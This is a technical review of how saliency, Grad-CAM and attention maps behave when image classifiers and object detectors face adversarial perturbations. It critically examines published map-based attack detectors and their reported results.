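$$M^{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} M(x + \eta_n), \qquad \eta_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

*DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining object detectors, cites a suggested noise level of 10% to 20% for SmoothGrad. A perturbation of 8/255 changes each value by at most about 3% of the brightness range, so SmoothGrad averages over a neighbourhood much larger than the attack. Its maps may therefore be similar before and after the attack.

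Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. At each ReLU, it discards negative gradients and any gradient at a unit that was inactive on the forward pass:

$$G^{l} = G^{l+1} \cdot \mathbf{1}[G^{l+1} > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[X^{l} > 0],$$

where $G^l$ is the gradient at layer $l$ and $X^l$ is the input to the ReLU. The resulting maps look sharper, though that doesn't make them more accurate.

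Integrated gradients deals with the problem of the dark face. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, often completely black, and adds up the gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the real image:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da .$$

These values sum over the whole image to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, but each value depends on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of a black dog get a value of zero even if the model relies on them heavily. *TriGuard* (2025) proposes measuring this dependence by computing one map from a black baseline and another from a blurred copy of the image, then taking the Euclidean distance between them. The image and the model are the same for both maps, so any distance is due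 to the baseline.

### Grad-CAM, worked by hand

Convolutional networks turn an image into a stack of small grids called channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Class activation mapping, or CAM, applies to networks that average each channel and feed the averages to one final linear layer. It uses that layer's weights $w_k$ to add up the channels cell by cell, as Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, set out:

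$$r_i = \sum_k w_k a_{ki},$$

where $a_{ki}$ is the activation of channel $k$ in cell $i$.

Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks by using gradients as weights. It averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each channel $A^k$, forms the weighted sum of the channels, and sets negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

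Suppose a network has two channels of 3 by 3 cells, one that responds to dog faces and one that responds to grass. For a photograph with a dog at the top left, the activations are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

To keep the arithmetic short, let every cell in a channel have the same gradient. For "dog", the gradient is 0.5 in the face channel and −0.25 in the grass channel, so these are also the averages. The weighted sum and the final map are

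$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-0.25\\1&0.25&-0.5\\-0.25&-0.5&-0.75\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&0.25&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

An attacker now perturbs the photograph, which changes the activations slightly:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}3&2&0\\2&2&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&2&3\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let each class's score be the sum of its weighted cells, before the negative values are dropped, plus a constant. The constant is 0 for "dog" and −6 for "ostrich", and the "ostrich" weights are 0.25 for faces and 0.5 for grass. The clean photograph scores 2 for "dog" and 1.25 for "ostrich". The altered one scores 1.5 and 2.25, so the label changes to "ostrich", with this map:

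$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5&1.5\\0.5&1&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can compare the two maps by their four brightest cells. These form the top-left block in the clean "dog" map and the bottom-right block in the altered "ostrich" map. The blocks share only the centre cell and cover seven cells in total, so their intersection over union is 1/7, or about 0.14.

The map's apparent shift away from the dog comes entirely from mapping a different class. The "dog" map of the altered photograph still has its four brightest cells in the top-left block, so its IoU with the clean "dog" map is 1. In the clean photograph, the "ostrich" and "dog" maps already differ, with an IoU of 1/7.

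### Removing parts, and attention

Leave-one-out maps don't need gradients. They cover one region of the image at a time and record how far the score falls:

$$\phi_i = y^c(x) - y^c(x \text{ without region } i).$$

This fails when regions can stand in for each other. If a model gives "dog" a score of 10 when it can see either eye and 0 when it can see neither, covering one eye changes nothing, and both eyes get zero. Shapley values solve this by averaging the effect of adding a region over every combination $S$ of the other regions. With $n$ regions and $v(S)$ for the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible,

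$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Each eye now gets 5. The number of combinations doubles with every extra region, so in practice programs estimate the sum from a sample. LIME, a related method, scores many randomly altered copies of the image and fits a simple linear model to the results.

To compute attention weights, a transformer derives a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from its internal description of each patch. With the queries and keys stacked into matrices $Q$ and $K$, and $d$ the length of each vector, the attention weights and the output for patch $t$ are

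$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_t = \sum_s A_{ts} v_s .$$

The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them add up to 1. If $v_s$ is close to zero, patch $s$ contributes little even with a large weight.

A raw attention map shows one layer, while attention rollout combines layers. It averages the attention heads (the parallel sets of weights in a layer), mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to allow for information that skips the attention step, and multiplies the layers together:

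$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)} .$$

For example, if patches 1 and 2 each put 20% of their attention on patch 1 and 80% on patch 2 in every layer, rollout attributes 40% of patch 1's output to patch 2 after one layer and 60% after two.

Raw attention and rollout are computed without specifying a class, so comparing them before and after an attack avoids the problem in the Grad-CAM example. But for the same reason, they can't show which parts of the image supported "ostrich" rather than "dog".

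### How far the maps move

In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022) attacked an unusually large set of images, the 38,245 of 50,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. They changed each image by one gradient step towards its least likely label, which changed the predicted label for 74.1% of them. They then compared the brightest cells in each image's 8-by-8 Grad-CAM map before and after the attack. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the overlap if both sets of cells were random.

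| Cells kept, of 64 | IoU, label changed | IoU, label unchanged | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.31 |

After successful attacks, the two maps shared about 6.6 of their ten brightest cells on average (an IoU of 0.490), compared with about 8.1 after failed attacks. Successful attacks moved the maps further, but they typically left around two-thirds of the brightest cells in place. Wu and colleagues describe this as heavy deviation and a strong indication of a successful attack. That seems too strong for any single image, since the averages don't show how much the results for successful and failed attacks overlap.

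All of these images were altered, including the quarter that kept their labels. The extra movement is therefore associated with a changed label, and an image may have been altered even if its map stays in place.

The vulnerable images also differed from the others before the attack. Wu and colleagues compared each clean map with the box around the labelled object and found an average IoU of 0.647 where the attack later succeeded and 0.701 where it failed. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in transformers that locate abnormal areas in brain scans. Under attack, the models lost less accuracy on scans where each patch used information from more of the other patches. Some of the difference between successful and failed attacks may therefore come from the kind of image.

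Wu and colleagues repeated their measurement with LIME. With eight regions kept, the before-and-after IoU was 0.138 for successful attacks and 0.212 for failed ones. The difference is in the same direction as in their original measurement, and they take this as confirmation. But LIME relies on random samples, so its maps can differ between two runs on the same image. Without a comparison of repeated runs on clean images, we can't tell how much of the low overlap the attacks caused.

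Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, found that attacks had a negligible effect on how closely explanation maps matched the outline of the object in a photograph. They measured the match for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME maps, using both intersection over union (IoU) and root mean square error. They used at most about 400 ImageNet photographs, keeping only those for which a segmentation model drew a clean outline of a single object. A one-step gradient sign attack reduced the accuracy of EfficientNetV2B0, a pre-trained classifier, from 89.94% to 58.73%, and an iterative one reduced it to 45.50%.

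Both studies may well be right, because they made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared the map after the attack with the map before it, while Nur and Sadat compared each map with the object. If the bright area moves from a dog's head to its flank, the overlap with the earlier map falls, but the overlap with the dog may not change. An examiner who has only the suspect image can only compare its map with the object, so Nur and Sadat's negative result is probably more relevant. But that result comes from a small, selected set of images and a model they chose partly because map methods worked better on it. Their averages also include the many attacked images that the model still classified correctly, which would dilute any shift in the rest.

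### The choice of class and of map

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ImageNet photographs on VGG16, an older convolutional network, with one-step, iterative and Carlini-Wagner attacks. They made each map for the class the network predicted, so the maps before and after an attack explained different classes. The two maps still looked the same with every existing method they tried, but they compared them by eye and did not measure the difference.

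One of those methods, Guided Backpropagation, is known to produce maps that depend little on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained parameters with random values, working back from the output layer, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what a model has learned should change greatly when those parameters are randomized. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided maps stayed largely the same and mostly traced the edges in the picture. A guided map that doesn't change after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the model still relies on the same area.

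Gu and Tresp argue that guided maps do contain some information about the class, hidden by the way people display them. For photographs containing several kinds of object, the maps for different classes lit up almost exactly the same pixels. The average brightness differed by anything from zero to about 80%, but the usual rescaling for display removes that difference. They therefore divide each map by its total brightness and subtract one class from another:

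$$D^k = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right),$$

where $s^k$ and $s^m$ are the maps for classes $k$ and $m$, $|s|$ is a map's total, and the calculation treats each colour separately. The difference shows which pixels support one class more than the other, and this map did move. On a picture of a vulture, it highlighted the head when an attack failed. When an attack made the network answer "kite", it highlighted the wings.

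The wings are still part of the bird, so someone who saw only the second map, without the vulture map for comparison, might see nothing wrong with it. Gu and Tresp, however, treat the shift as a move to the wrong evidence.

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* is the most careful of these studies about following a class. It used a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 and mapped both the true and the false class, before and after the attack. The outcome depended on the attack:

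| Attack | Map | True class | False class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (small changes everywhere) | Saliency | Spreads out around the object | Spreads out around the object |
| PGD | Grad-CAM | Strongly distorted | Moves to where the true class's map had been |
| Pixel attack (large changes to a few pixels) | Saliency | Barely changes | Moves towards the altered pixels |
| Pixel attack | Grad-CAM | Barely changes | Moves towards or away from the altered pixels |

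The Grad-CAM result for PGD counts against the misplaced-map hypothesis. Software normally computes the map for the predicted label, and when it does, the bright area stays on the object, although the attack has changed which class that area supports.

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* bases these findings on only three examples of the pixel attack and two of PGD for each kind of map, and it gives no measure of distance. Its saliency maps use Guided Backpropagation, which tends to trace visible structure, so some of the diffusion under PGD might be the faint texture of the perturbation itself.

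### Attack or ordinary noise

Cameras and compression also change pixels, so a shift is informative only if attacks cause more of it than harmless noise. Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *NoiseCAM*, tested this on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. They used DLFuzz, a program that looks for perturbations that change the label and also activate as many of the network's units as possible. It found at least one for 48% of the 5,000 images they tried. For each perturbation $N_a$, they generated random noise $N_g$ with the same mean and standard deviation, then compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps $H$ layer by layer using cosine similarity:

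$$G[S, S+N] = \frac{H(S)\cdot H(S+N)}{\lVert H(S)\rVert\,\lVert H(S+N)\rVert} .$$

Here $S$ is the clean image, and 1 means the two heatmaps have the same pattern. Both kinds of change altered the heatmaps. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project, had also reported this. The perturbations altered them more, especially in the deeper layers. One deep layer, the first in the network's fifth block, was sensitive to both.

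Tan and colleagues call a layer compromised if an attack moves its map further than the median shift caused by random noise. They report a roughly 40% to 80% chance of this, depending on the attack's strength. Random noise exceeds its own median half the time, so at 40% the attack passed that threshold less often than noise did. Perturbations scaled down to a quarter of their original strength moved the maps more than those scaled up two or four times, so the shift didn't simply grow with the attack's strength.

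They concluded that the size of the shift was an unreliable signal and designed a different map, NoiseCAM, to isolate the perturbation. It starts from a Grad-CAM-like weight $w_k$ for each channel and subtracts the positive part of the gradient $g^k_{ij}$ in each cell:

$$M^{\text{noise}}_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(w_k - \text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\big)A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

NoiseCAM is based on the idea that channel-wide weights let through both the object and the perturbation, while cell-by-cell weights keep mainly the object, so the difference should leave the perturbation. In the paper's illustration, the map was blank for a clean picture of a space shuttle and for a copy with random noise, but showed clusters for the attacked copy. The random noise was as strong as the perturbation, but it was spread evenly while the perturbation was clustered. NoiseCAM may be responding to that clustering.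 If so, compression artefacts would be a harder test, because they also have a spatial pattern.

The evidence for transformers is thinner. Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning the Chaos*, trained a transformer to label faces as male or female. Its accuracy was 99.58% on clean photographs, 97.80% with random noise, and 0.42% under PGD. They show last-layer attention weights for two faces, each under several attacks and kinds of noise. The attention shifted slightly even under noise that didn't change the predicted label, and in one case the model's confidence fell by 25%. They don't measure how far attention shifted under either attacks or noise, so the comparison rests on the examples from these two faces.

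### Moving the attention on purpose

In the studies above, the attacker wanted a wrong label, and any change in the map was a side effect. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) targeted the attention itself in *Corrupting Attention*. They attacked detection transformers, a type of object detector. In these models, an encoder made of a stack of attention layers processes the image, and then a decoder produces the bounding boxes.

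The attacker first runs the object detector on the clean image and marks the set $\mathcal{O}$ of patches that lie inside boxes scoring above 0.5. For these patches, the attacker takes the attention logits $Z = QK^\top/\sqrt{d}$, the numbers that go into the softmax, and chooses false values $Z^\star$ for them. PGD then changes the pixels to bring the real logits closer to the false ones, by minimising

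$$\frac{1}{n_h|\mathcal{O}|S}\sum_{m=1}^{n_h}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{O}}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(Z^{(m)}_{ts}(x+\delta) - Z^{\star(m)}_{ts}\big)^2,$$

where $n_h$ is the number of attention heads and $S$ the number of patches. The budget was 8/255, with ten steps of 2/255. The formula contains no term for the boxes or labels, so the attack ignores the object detector's output while it runs.

Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of false value. The table shows what each does to a patch with logits 3, 1 and 0, and how it affects the mean average precision of two object detectors over 5,000 photographs. Mean average precision is a score out of 100 for finding, labelling and placing objects correctly.

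| Change to the attention | Logits 3, 1, 0 become | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 3, 1, 0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise in the pixels | no target | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion: attend to everything equally | 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: reverse the order | 0, 2, 3 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression: attend most to the least relevant patch | 0, 0, 3 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
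| Permutation: shuffle | for example 1, 0, 3 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

AFOG, an earlier attack with the same budget and number of steps, targets the detection loss and reduced scores to 4.1 and 7.3. Its designers had noticed that the encoder's attention collapsed as a side effect. When AFOG failed, the attention kept some of its structure, so damaged attention and missed objects seem to occur together in these models.

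The attack also partly works on another model. Images made to attack DETR-R50 lowered the score of a DINO detector with a similar backbone (the network that turns pixels into patch descriptions) from 49.2 to 12.19.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the attention itself is vulnerable. That is plausible, since four quite different distortions all worked, but it isn't proven. The perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the attention, and it probably corrupts both the attention weights and the features they combine. Inserting the corrupted attention weights into an otherwise clean network would separate the two effects, but they don't report doing so. They also illustrate the attention collapse only with pictures, so the size of the shift is unknown.

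The permutation attack is the biggest problem for using attention as evidence. If it reaches its target, each patch's attention weights keep the same values but are assigned to the wrong patches. A check for unusually flat or scattered attention would catch dispersion but could miss this change.

### Misplaced maps on clean images

Wu and colleagues also measured how often maps are misplaced on clean images. They adjusted the bright area of each image's map to the size of the object's box and measured the overlap (IoU) between the two. The IoU was below 0.5 in 5,857 of the 38,245 images, or 15%, even though the classifier had labeled them correctly, typically with high confidence. They infer that the model relied on features unrelated to the object, such as the background.

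Because 15.3% of clean images also have an IoU below 0.5, a low IoU is only limited evidence of an attack. Even if every altered image fell below 0.5, an IoU that low would be only about 6.5 times as probable for an altered image as for a clean one (100% divided by 15.3%). The ratio is lower if some attacks leave the map in place. A stricter threshold might work better, but Wu and colleagues give no figures for one.

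The 15% is probably an underestimate for the images an examiner would look at. It excludes the 11,755 clean images that the model got wrong, and an examiner is most likely to be looking at an image because the model got it wrong. The measure is also too easy to pass when the object is large. If a box fills 80% of the picture, any area of the same size overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.6, so even the worst possible map passes. For small objects, the 15% may be an overestimate, since a grid of 8 by 8 cells is too coarse to match their outlines closely.

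Scattered maps aren't unique to attacked images either. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that ordinarily trained models produce noisy, diffuse maps on clean images, and that adversarial training makes them sparser. To reveal a PGD attack, the added diffusion would have to be distinguishable from what clean images already show. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) found that some methods produce diffuse maps for both clean and attacked inputs to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It also describes an attack that moves CLIP's maps to the background while keeping the original prediction, so a misplaced map doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction.

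Attention maps often have bright spots even when the image has not been attacked. Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that many vision transformers develop abnormally large internal values in a few patches, mostly in plain background such as sky. These patches show up as bright spots in attention maps, and the models appear to use them to store information about the whole image. Adding a few spare tokens to the input, called registers, gave the models another place to store this information and removed the spots.

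### Working without the original

All the paired studies start from a clean image, which an examiner seldom has. Tan and colleagues tried to construct a substitute from the suspect image. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Compress the image with principal component analysis, keeping 99% of its information, and treat the result as the clean version.
2. Subtract this version from the suspect image, and treat the remainder as noise.
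3. Generate at least 50 sets of random noise with the same mean and standard deviation, and add each to the clean version.
4. Compute how far this harmless noise moves the Grad-CAM map of a sensitive layer.
5. Flag the suspect image if its own map has moved further than that.

This method compares the suspect image with a range of normal variation, which most of the paired studies don't do. But it depends on the compression removing the perturbation while leaving everything the model needs, and Tan and colleagues found it unreliable.

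Their test of a simpler cleaning method, a light blur, suggests how this can go wrong. After they blurred three versions of the space shuttle picture, VGG-16 labelled the attacked version "volcano" and labelled both the version with random noise and the original "matchstick". A map computed from the blurred original would have explained a mistake that the blur had caused.

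## Detector trials against attacks that ignore the detector

A good result in an unaware trial shows that the attacks leave a detectable signal in the model. An informed attacker might still be able to avoid leaving that signal. The signal also may not come from the map, because most map-based detectors combine the map with something else.

Researchers have built these detectors in four main ways. Some train a second classifier on the maps of clean and attacked images. Others reduce the map to one number, such as its spread, and set a threshold. A third group trains a network to reproduce normal maps and flags any map it reproduces badly. The rest disturb the image, sometimes using the map to do so, and check whether the model's response stays the same.

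### Blending the map into the image

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, published enough figures to separate the map's contribution from everything else. Their detector works as follows:

1. Classify the suspect image and compute its Grad-CAM map for the predicted class.
2. Overlay the map on the image. A proportion $\theta$ sets how strongly.
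3. Classify the blended image.
4. Flag the suspect image if the label has changed.

Ye and colleagues rely on the misplaced-map hypothesis, the idea that the map of an attacked photograph highlights the wrong area. If so, emphasising the highlighted area should change the label of an attacked photograph but not of a clean one, where the map highlights the object itself, such as a dog.

The trials attacked VGG16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, using the fast gradient sign method and the $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives the percentage of images flagged using the map alone. The paper reports how many clean images kept their label, so the false-positive rate here is the percentage that did not.

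| $\theta$ | VGG16: clean | Fast gradient | Carlini-Wagner | ResNet-50: clean | Fast gradient | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 18.4 | 30.4 | 14.8 | 22.2 | 27.2 |
| 0.2 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| 0.3 | 21.8 | 53.5 | 63.8 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 64.1 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 68.4 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 83.3 | 77.2 |

On ResNet-50 at a proportion of 0.5, the detector flagged 83.3% of the fast-gradient images and 77.2% of the Carlini-Wagner images, but it also flagged 76.3% of clean images, since only 23.7% kept their label. The likelihood ratio, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, measures how many times more probable a flag is for an altered image than for a clean one. It is 1.09 for the fast gradient attack and 1.01 for Carlini-Wagner, so a flag is almost worthless as evidence of an attack. The best ratios in the table, 3.5 and 5.8,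 come from VGG16 at a proportion of 0.1, where the detector missed most of the attacked images.

Ye and colleagues then applied either colour reversal, which swaps the red and blue channels, or mean subtraction, which removes the average brightness. Both disturbances are meant to break up the perturbation's pattern while leaving the object's outline intact.

They also ran feature squeezing, a well-known detector that doesn't use maps. It simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of brightness levels, and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The table shows the percentage flagged on VGG16.

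| Method | $\theta$ | Clean | Fast gradient | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reversal | 0 (no map) | 5.2 | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| Colour reversal | 0.1 | 5.7 | 69.5 | 47.8 |
| Colour reversal | 0.5 | 21.3 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| Mean subtraction | 0 (no map) | 6.3 | 82.8 | 63.8 |
| Mean subtraction | 0.1 | 6.3 | 82.8 | 69.6 |
| Mean subtraction | 0.2 | 7.5 | 82.2 | 73.9 |
| Mean subtraction | 0.5 | 21.8 | 85.1 | 78.3 |
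| Feature squeezing | no map | 21.4 | 50.6 | 91.5 |

Most of the detection happens without the map. Mean subtraction alone caught 82.8% of the fast-gradient images and 63.8% of the Carlini-Wagner images. Adding the map at 0.1 left the fast-gradient rate unchanged and raised the Carlini-Wagner rate by 5.8 points. Adding the map at 0.1 to colour reversal instead lowered both rates, with the Carlini-Wagner rate falling by 5.8 points.

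These differences probably amount to only a few images. Every Carlini-Wagner rate that Ye and colleagues report for their own method on VGG16 matches a whole number of images out of 69. If 69 was the sample size, adding the map raised the number of images caught from 44 to 48 in one case and lowered it from 37 to 33 in the other.

The map probably adds a little to mean subtraction. Adding it at 0.2 raised the Carlini-Wagner detection rate by 10.1 points and false alarms by only 1.2. On ResNet-50, adding it at 0.1 raised the two detection rates from 88.2% to 89.2% and from 68.5% to 72.8%, while false alarms fell from 7.4% to 6.4%. But overlaying any pattern disturbs the image, and Ye and colleagues didn't try blending in a map from a different photograph, so we can't tell whether it matters where the map is bright.

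They conclude that their method performs at least as well as feature squeezing and is more general. They compare the map at 0.1, which has a false-positive rate of about 6%, with feature squeezing, which has a rate of 21.4%. The row for mean subtraction at 0.5 is a fairer match because its false-positive rate is 21.8%. At that setting, the map method caught far more fast-gradient images than feature squeezing (85.1% against 50.6%) but fewer Carlini-Wagner images (78.3% against 91.5%). Mean subtraction without any map already beats feature squeezing on the fast-gradient attack, so the map can't account for much of that advantage.

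Ye and colleagues left out their CIFAR-10 results, partly because the 32-by-32 images gave poor maps and made detection difficult. Their headline figure of over 80% therefore excludes a dataset on which they expected the method to perform poorly.

### Training a second classifier

Zhang and colleagues computed gradient maps for clean and attacked images, stacked each map on its image as extra channels, and trained a second network to tell the two groups apart. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the second network was at least 99% accurate on both groups. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it caught between 84% and 94% of attacked images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 7% to 11% of clean ones.

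Because the second network received both the image and the map, it could have succeeded using only the image. Zhang and colleagues don't report a version trained on maps alone, but they describe a simpler detector trained only on the classifier's first-layer features, which was about 99% accurate on both clean and attacked images. (The paper gives 99.1% as its "false positive rate", which is almost certainly a slip for its accuracy on clean images.) The map therefore wasn't needed to catch attacks that ignore the detector. They added it because they hoped it would make the detector harder to attack.

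The trained detector's accuracy also depended on the attacks used to train it. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the largest fast-gradient perturbations was only 58% accurate on the smallest ones. Detectors trained on small perturbations did better and usually recognised larger ones too. In an earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, detectors trained on one attack method and tested on another were 64% to 99% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 74% to 90% accurate on the ImageNet subset.

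A related method by Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai trains a classifier on SHAP signatures. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and the signature includes the values for every class, not just the predicted one. According to Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, this makes the input large and requires a lot of computation, and the method does worse on attacks that weren't in its training set. One advantage of using every class is that the signature doesn't depend on which class an examiner chooses to explain.

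### Reducing the map to one number

A single statistic is easier to interpret than a second network. Yap, Xu and Prabhu, in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, used Shannon entropy,

$$Q = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in the map that have value $i$. A map with three pixels of value 0 and one of value 8 has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and a map with four different values has 2 bits. They expected attacks to scatter the map and so raise its entropy.

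On ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small classifier, the average entropy was 15.27 for clean images, 15.46 after a targeted attack, and 15.50 and 15.51 after fast-gradient attacks of two strengths. The average rose after each attack, as expected, but by less than 2%. Yap and colleagues don't report detection rates or how much entropy varies between images, so their claim that entropy is an effective detector has little support.

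The entropy values also look odd. SqueezeNet normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and a map of that size reaches its maximum entropy, 15.61 bits, only when every pixel has a different value. The average for clean images is already 98% of that maximum. The statistic may therefore mostly reflect how many pixels share exactly the same value, which has little to do with which parts of the image influence the model's output.

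*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested a more promising statistic much more thoroughly. It computed leave-one-out maps by masking one pixel at a time, then measured the spread of the values with the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. For example, if the middle half runs from −0.001 to 0.001 for a clean image and an attack widens it to between −0.02 and 0.02, the interquartile range rises from 0.002 to 0.04.

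Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks push images into unstable regions, where small changes affect the model's output more. That fits attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, because the image then lies close to the boundary between two classes. An attacker who pushes further gets a more confident wrong answer, and the spread of attribution scores at the output then becomes a poor signal, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. ML-LOO therefore also measures the spread for neurons in intermediate layers and combines all the measurements with a logistic regression fitted to clean and attacked images.

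Entropy and the interquartile range ignore position, so shuffling a map's values among its pixels would change neither statistic. ML-LOO could therefore work perfectly even if every attacked image's map stayed on the right object, and its success isn't evidence for the misplaced-map hypothesis.

It did succeed when the training and test attacks matched. These are results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the share of attacked images caught when 1% of clean ones are wrongly flagged:

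| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 86% |
| PGD | PGD | 0.999 | 96% |
| Fast gradient | Fast gradient | 0.997 | 82% |
| Carlini-Wagner | PGD | 0.879 | 21% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Fast gradient | 0.796 | 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 0.711 | 12% |

Yang and colleagues say the detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner images can detect attacks they hadn't seen. That was true of some attacks, including one that uses only the model's decisions, of which ML-LOO caught 82%. But the description is generous where the detection rate was only 4%.

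In the last row, the detector trained on images with a range of confidence levels and missed most of the low-confidence ones, although it had caught 86% of what seem to be the same kind of image after training on that kind alone. So the detector seems to learn how a particular set of attacked images looks, and training on more varied images doesn't necessarily fix that.

A detector can also have a high AUC and still miss most altered images when few false positives are allowed. With another combination of dataset and network, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.964 against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack but caught only 12% of the altered images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Another detector, which measures how unusual the network's internal activations are, had a lower AUC of 0.947 but caught 41% at the same false-positive rate.

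The amount of computation ML-LOO needs is a further obstacle to using it on ordinary photographs. The number of times the network has to run grows with the number of pixels, and a 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176. Yang and colleagues suggest masking only a random sample of pixels to reduce the number of runs.

### Learning what normal maps look like

Ko and Lim trained their detector without attacked images. For each digit from 0 to 9, they collected the gradient maps of training images that the classifier had given that label, and trained a small network to compress each map from 784 values to 64 and rebuild it. To check an image, the detector runs its gradient map through the network for the predicted label and flags the image if the reconstruction error is large.

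This deals with the problem of choosing a class. If an attack makes a classifier label a 7 as a 3, Ko and Lim compare the attacked image's "3" map with the "3" maps of images that normally receive that label. They don't need the original image, so an examiner could in principle do the same.

With a perturbation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AUC averaged 0.958 for the fast gradient attack and 0.994 for PGD. Ko and Lim tested only MNIST digits, which are centred, similar in size and drawn on an empty background, so normal maps for the same digit look much alike. Dogs in photographs vary widely in position, pose and background. A network that learned to rebuild the normal maps for such varied images might also rebuild many abnormal maps well.

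Ko and Lim compare their detector's accuracy with published figures for four detectors that don't use maps. One of these reduces noise in the image and checks whether the label changes. It was more accurate than Ko and Lim's detector on the fast gradient attack at every strength (95.1% against 92.3% at strength 0.1, for example), but theirs was slightly more accurate on PGD. The comparison is loose because the other figures come from a separate paper, which partly used a different iterative attack.

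### Adding noise and comparing the maps

Newer detectors often disturb the image and measure how much the map changes. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add random noise $\eta$ to a suspect image $x$ and measure two changes:

$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x+\eta) - Z(x)\rVert_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert \text{IG}(x+\eta) - \text{IG}(x)\rVert_1 .$$

Here $Z$ is the list of raw class scores, IG is the integrated-gradients map, and the double bars denote the sum of the sizes of all the changes. PASA flags the image if either sum falls outside the range learned from clean images.

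Their own mathematics suggests that the two measurements may be largely redundant. For a model with a single layer, where $F(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, they derive the approximation

$$\delta_2 \approx |F(x+\eta) - F(x)| \cdot \frac{\sum_i |w_i \eta_i|}{\left|\sum_i w_i \eta_i\right|} .$$

The fraction depends on the weights and the noise but not on the image. With weights of 2 and −1 and noise of 0.1 in both pixels, it equals 0.3 divided by 0.1, or 3. If the noise changes the model's output by 0.05, the map changes by about 0.15, whether or not anyone attacked the image. In this simple model, the map therefore gives no information beyond the change in output.

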